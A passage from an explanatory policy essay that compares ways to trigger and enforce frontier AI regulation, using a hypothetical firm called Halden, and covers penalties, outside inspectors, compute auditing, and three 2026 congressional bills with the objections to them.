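|---|---|---|---|
| *When the company has the capability* | *Now* | *Year 1* | *Year 3* |
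| Fixed threshold of 10^26 | Now | Not by year 3 | Not by year 3 |
| Fixed threshold of 10^25 | Now | Now | Not by year 3 |
| 10^26, cut sixfold every year | Now | Year 1 | Year 3 |
| A tenth of the largest training run | Now | Not by year 3 | Not by year 3 |
| Revenue above $500 million | Now | Year 3 | Not by year 3 |
| Research spending above $1 billion | Now | Now | Not by year 3 |
| Test for the capability | Now | Year 1 | Year 3 |
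| Loss limit at Halden's current level | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |

The fixed threshold of 10^26 misses two of the three companies that end up with the capability. The rule based on revenue reaches the follower two years late. The spending trigger reaches it a year early, which is useful if the purpose is to have safeguards ready. The falling threshold matches the capability exactly only because the regulator in the example has a perfect estimate. If the estimate were a year out of date, the rule would reach the follower in year 2 and the startup in year 4.

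The loss limit applies to Halden's next model, not its current one, so it would slow new capabilities without controlling the capability Halden already has. The example also assumes that capability rises as loss falls. If the follower reached the capability by heavy reinforcement learning on a weaker pretrained model, the loss limit might never apply to it.

No trigger in the table is good at everything, but spending and tests complement each other. A regulator can use spending to identify in advance which companies to watch, then use tests to decide which models need strict precautions. A startup that spends $40 million would still escape testing unless the law also let the regulator designate individual models, as the EU's does.

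### What the trigger sets off

If a single threshold triggers every duty, developers can save a lot of money by staying just below it. Halden could avoid $34 million in compliance costs with a $3 million workaround. If crossing the threshold only meant registering the model and reporting incidents, at a cost of $1 million, the workaround would cost more than it saved. Heavier duties could then start in steps as the evidence of danger grew, with outside tests after registration and a pause on release only after a bad test result. Each step would need its own trigger, and a crude one that is easy to apply is acceptable for the lightest duties.

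**Penalties** can also grow with the company. With the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover and a 20% chance of paying it, skipping an assessment is profitable only if it brings a release forward by more than about three weeks, as calculated earlier. That threshold is the same whether the company's turnover is $50 million or $50 billion, because the fine and the gain both grow in proportion to turnover. A fixed fine of $1 million might ruin the smaller company and would be trivial for the larger one.

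However, the EU bases the fine on the previous year's turnover, which makes it too small for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Using the latest quarter's turnover multiplied by four would correct this. For companies with little revenue, the law could use a share of research spending instead. In the example, 3% of the follower's revenue is $3 million, and 3% of its spending is $36 million.

Inspectors inside companies would raise the chance of detection. If that chance rose from 20% to 80%, Halden would profit from an early release only if it gained more than 12 weeks of sales.

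Outside reviews of this kind have so far been voluntary. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its broad conclusions about risk and describe which evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but readers can't check METR's conclusions without that evidence. A government inspector could see the evidence, keep it secret and still act on it.

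Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) supports the idea but wants a law that requires it of every company. Under a voluntary arrangement, the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to admit outside evaluators.

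Inspectors also need something to measure, so Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every use of their chips and publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much goes to making models more capable, with an auditor checking the figures. In one of their illustrations, a slowdown cuts that share from 66% to 20%, and over half of the chips serve customers. A company could cheat by renting extra chips elsewhere or by classifying capability research as safety work. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%. For a company with a million H100s, that would be 60,000 chips, enough at peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic to do 10^26 operations in under three weeks. The method could therefore verify a large slowdown but not a complete halt.

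**Approval before release** keeps a model off the market until the regulator agrees. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, a company can release its model, and the Commission must find a problem before restricting the model. Requiring approval prevents harm that no fine can repair, but it makes every delay at the regulator expensive for the company. Halden could afford to wait at $10 million a month, but a startup with one product might not survive the delay.

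**Rules that take effect only when compliance is cheap** are meant to answer that worry. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a paper for the legal research group LawAI, proposes "automatability triggers". A legislature would pass a rule now, but it would take effect only when AI could do most of the compliance work and had brought the cost below a set level. AI systems could run the evaluations, write the transparency reports and watch for incidents. Startups would gain most, since they can't spread the cost of a compliance team over billions in revenue. O'Keefe and Frazier say they are on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, which makes the idea a plausible compromise.

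Automating compliance works best for paperwork. Some costs are expected to remain however good AI becomes, and most of Halden's cost came from the delay. In nuclear power, quality requirements have raised the cost of concrete by an estimated 23% and of steel by 41%, and software would remove only part of those increases.

Timing is a harder problem, because an AI that can reliably evaluate another model and write up the risks can probably do a good deal of AI research too. A safety rule that waited for such an AI might start just as the danger became serious. Someone would also have to certify that the tools were good enough, and the companies best placed to build them are the ones the rule would regulate. Waiting for the tools therefore makes more sense for a duty to file detailed reports than for a power to stop a dangerous model.

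### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws, so SB 53 would survive.

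| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Don Beyer |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | The government can block a dangerous model | The company needs approval | The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |
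| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | The regulator can require them |
| Republican backers | None | None | One |

FRONTIER is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR is a licensing system, which Hashim and colleagues regard as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. Schiff's bill relies on independent organisations as inspectors, while the SAFE AI Act puts government staff inside the companies.

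SAFE comes closest to a rule that tightens with capability. The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. The center could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which in effect would let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill doesn't specify how to measure growth, so the regulator would have to take up the argument between Pachocki and Kaplan. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If it had been in force in July, Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI.

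The bill's main weakness is its schedule. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If methods improved sixfold a year, a compute threshold set today would be almost 15 times too high by then.

SAFE is still a discussion draft. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, but President Trump, who promised in September that the government wouldn't limit AI development, could veto any of the three.

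### Objections to stricter rules

Capability tests are immature, as Anthropic's inconclusive tests of biological knowledge showed. Even with METR's unusual access in October, its researchers and Anthropic's remained very uncertain about how to interpret some of the evidence. This uncertainty is a good reason not to let one test score decide whom a law covers. It is a weaker reason to delay the law because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, much of the value of early regulation comes from helping governments learn what the dangers are.

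Legislators have to decide whether a company may release a model when a test result is unclear. Requiring the company to wait gives it a reason to pay for better tests, whereas allowing release lets it gain from vague ones, but waiting also delays some harmless models. A sensible law could base the delay on the stakes, with a short one for most unclear results and a longer one where the test concerns biological weapons.

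Strict rules may also entrench the leading companies, because a fixed cost favors large firms. In the example, the startup eventually has to take the capability test too, but by then it has the capability that worried regulators about Halden. Exempting it would protect competition but leave the danger in place. A better answer is to make the tests cheap for small companies, through public funding or the kind of automation that O'Keefe and Frazier describe.

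If leading companies expected strict rules to protect them, they would probably lobby for such rules. Anthropic supported SB 53, but a federal bill it circulated to lawmakers this fall was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Hashim, who favors stronger regulation, thinks the draft might even have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This suggests Anthropic saw strict federal rules more as a burden on itself than as a barrier to its rivals.

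Companies could also move abroad to avoid the rules. But a company would gain little by moving its headquarters if a rule applies to anyone selling in the market, as the EU's does, and leaving the American market would cost a company like OpenAI far more than complying. Limits on training are easier to escape, since a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. But it would need a new site with enough power and chips, and American export rules control where the best chips go.

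Foreign competitors are the more serious problem, because an American limit on training doesn't apply to them. Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks in late November, according to Faisal. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so the delay was about a fifth of that lead. The United States could probably take several delays of that length without losing its lead. A year-long limit would erase the lead if Chinese developers kept their pace, and would erase it sooner if they obtained the unused methods that American companies had developed in the meantime.

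A company that doesn't relocate can still keep its best model for internal use. The lowest point on Anthropic's loss curve is a system that it uses internally and doesn't sell. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using such a model for AI research. Without such a rule, requiring approval at release gives a company a reason to spend months using a model to help build its successor before seeking approval to sell it. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before internal use, once its 18 months had passed.
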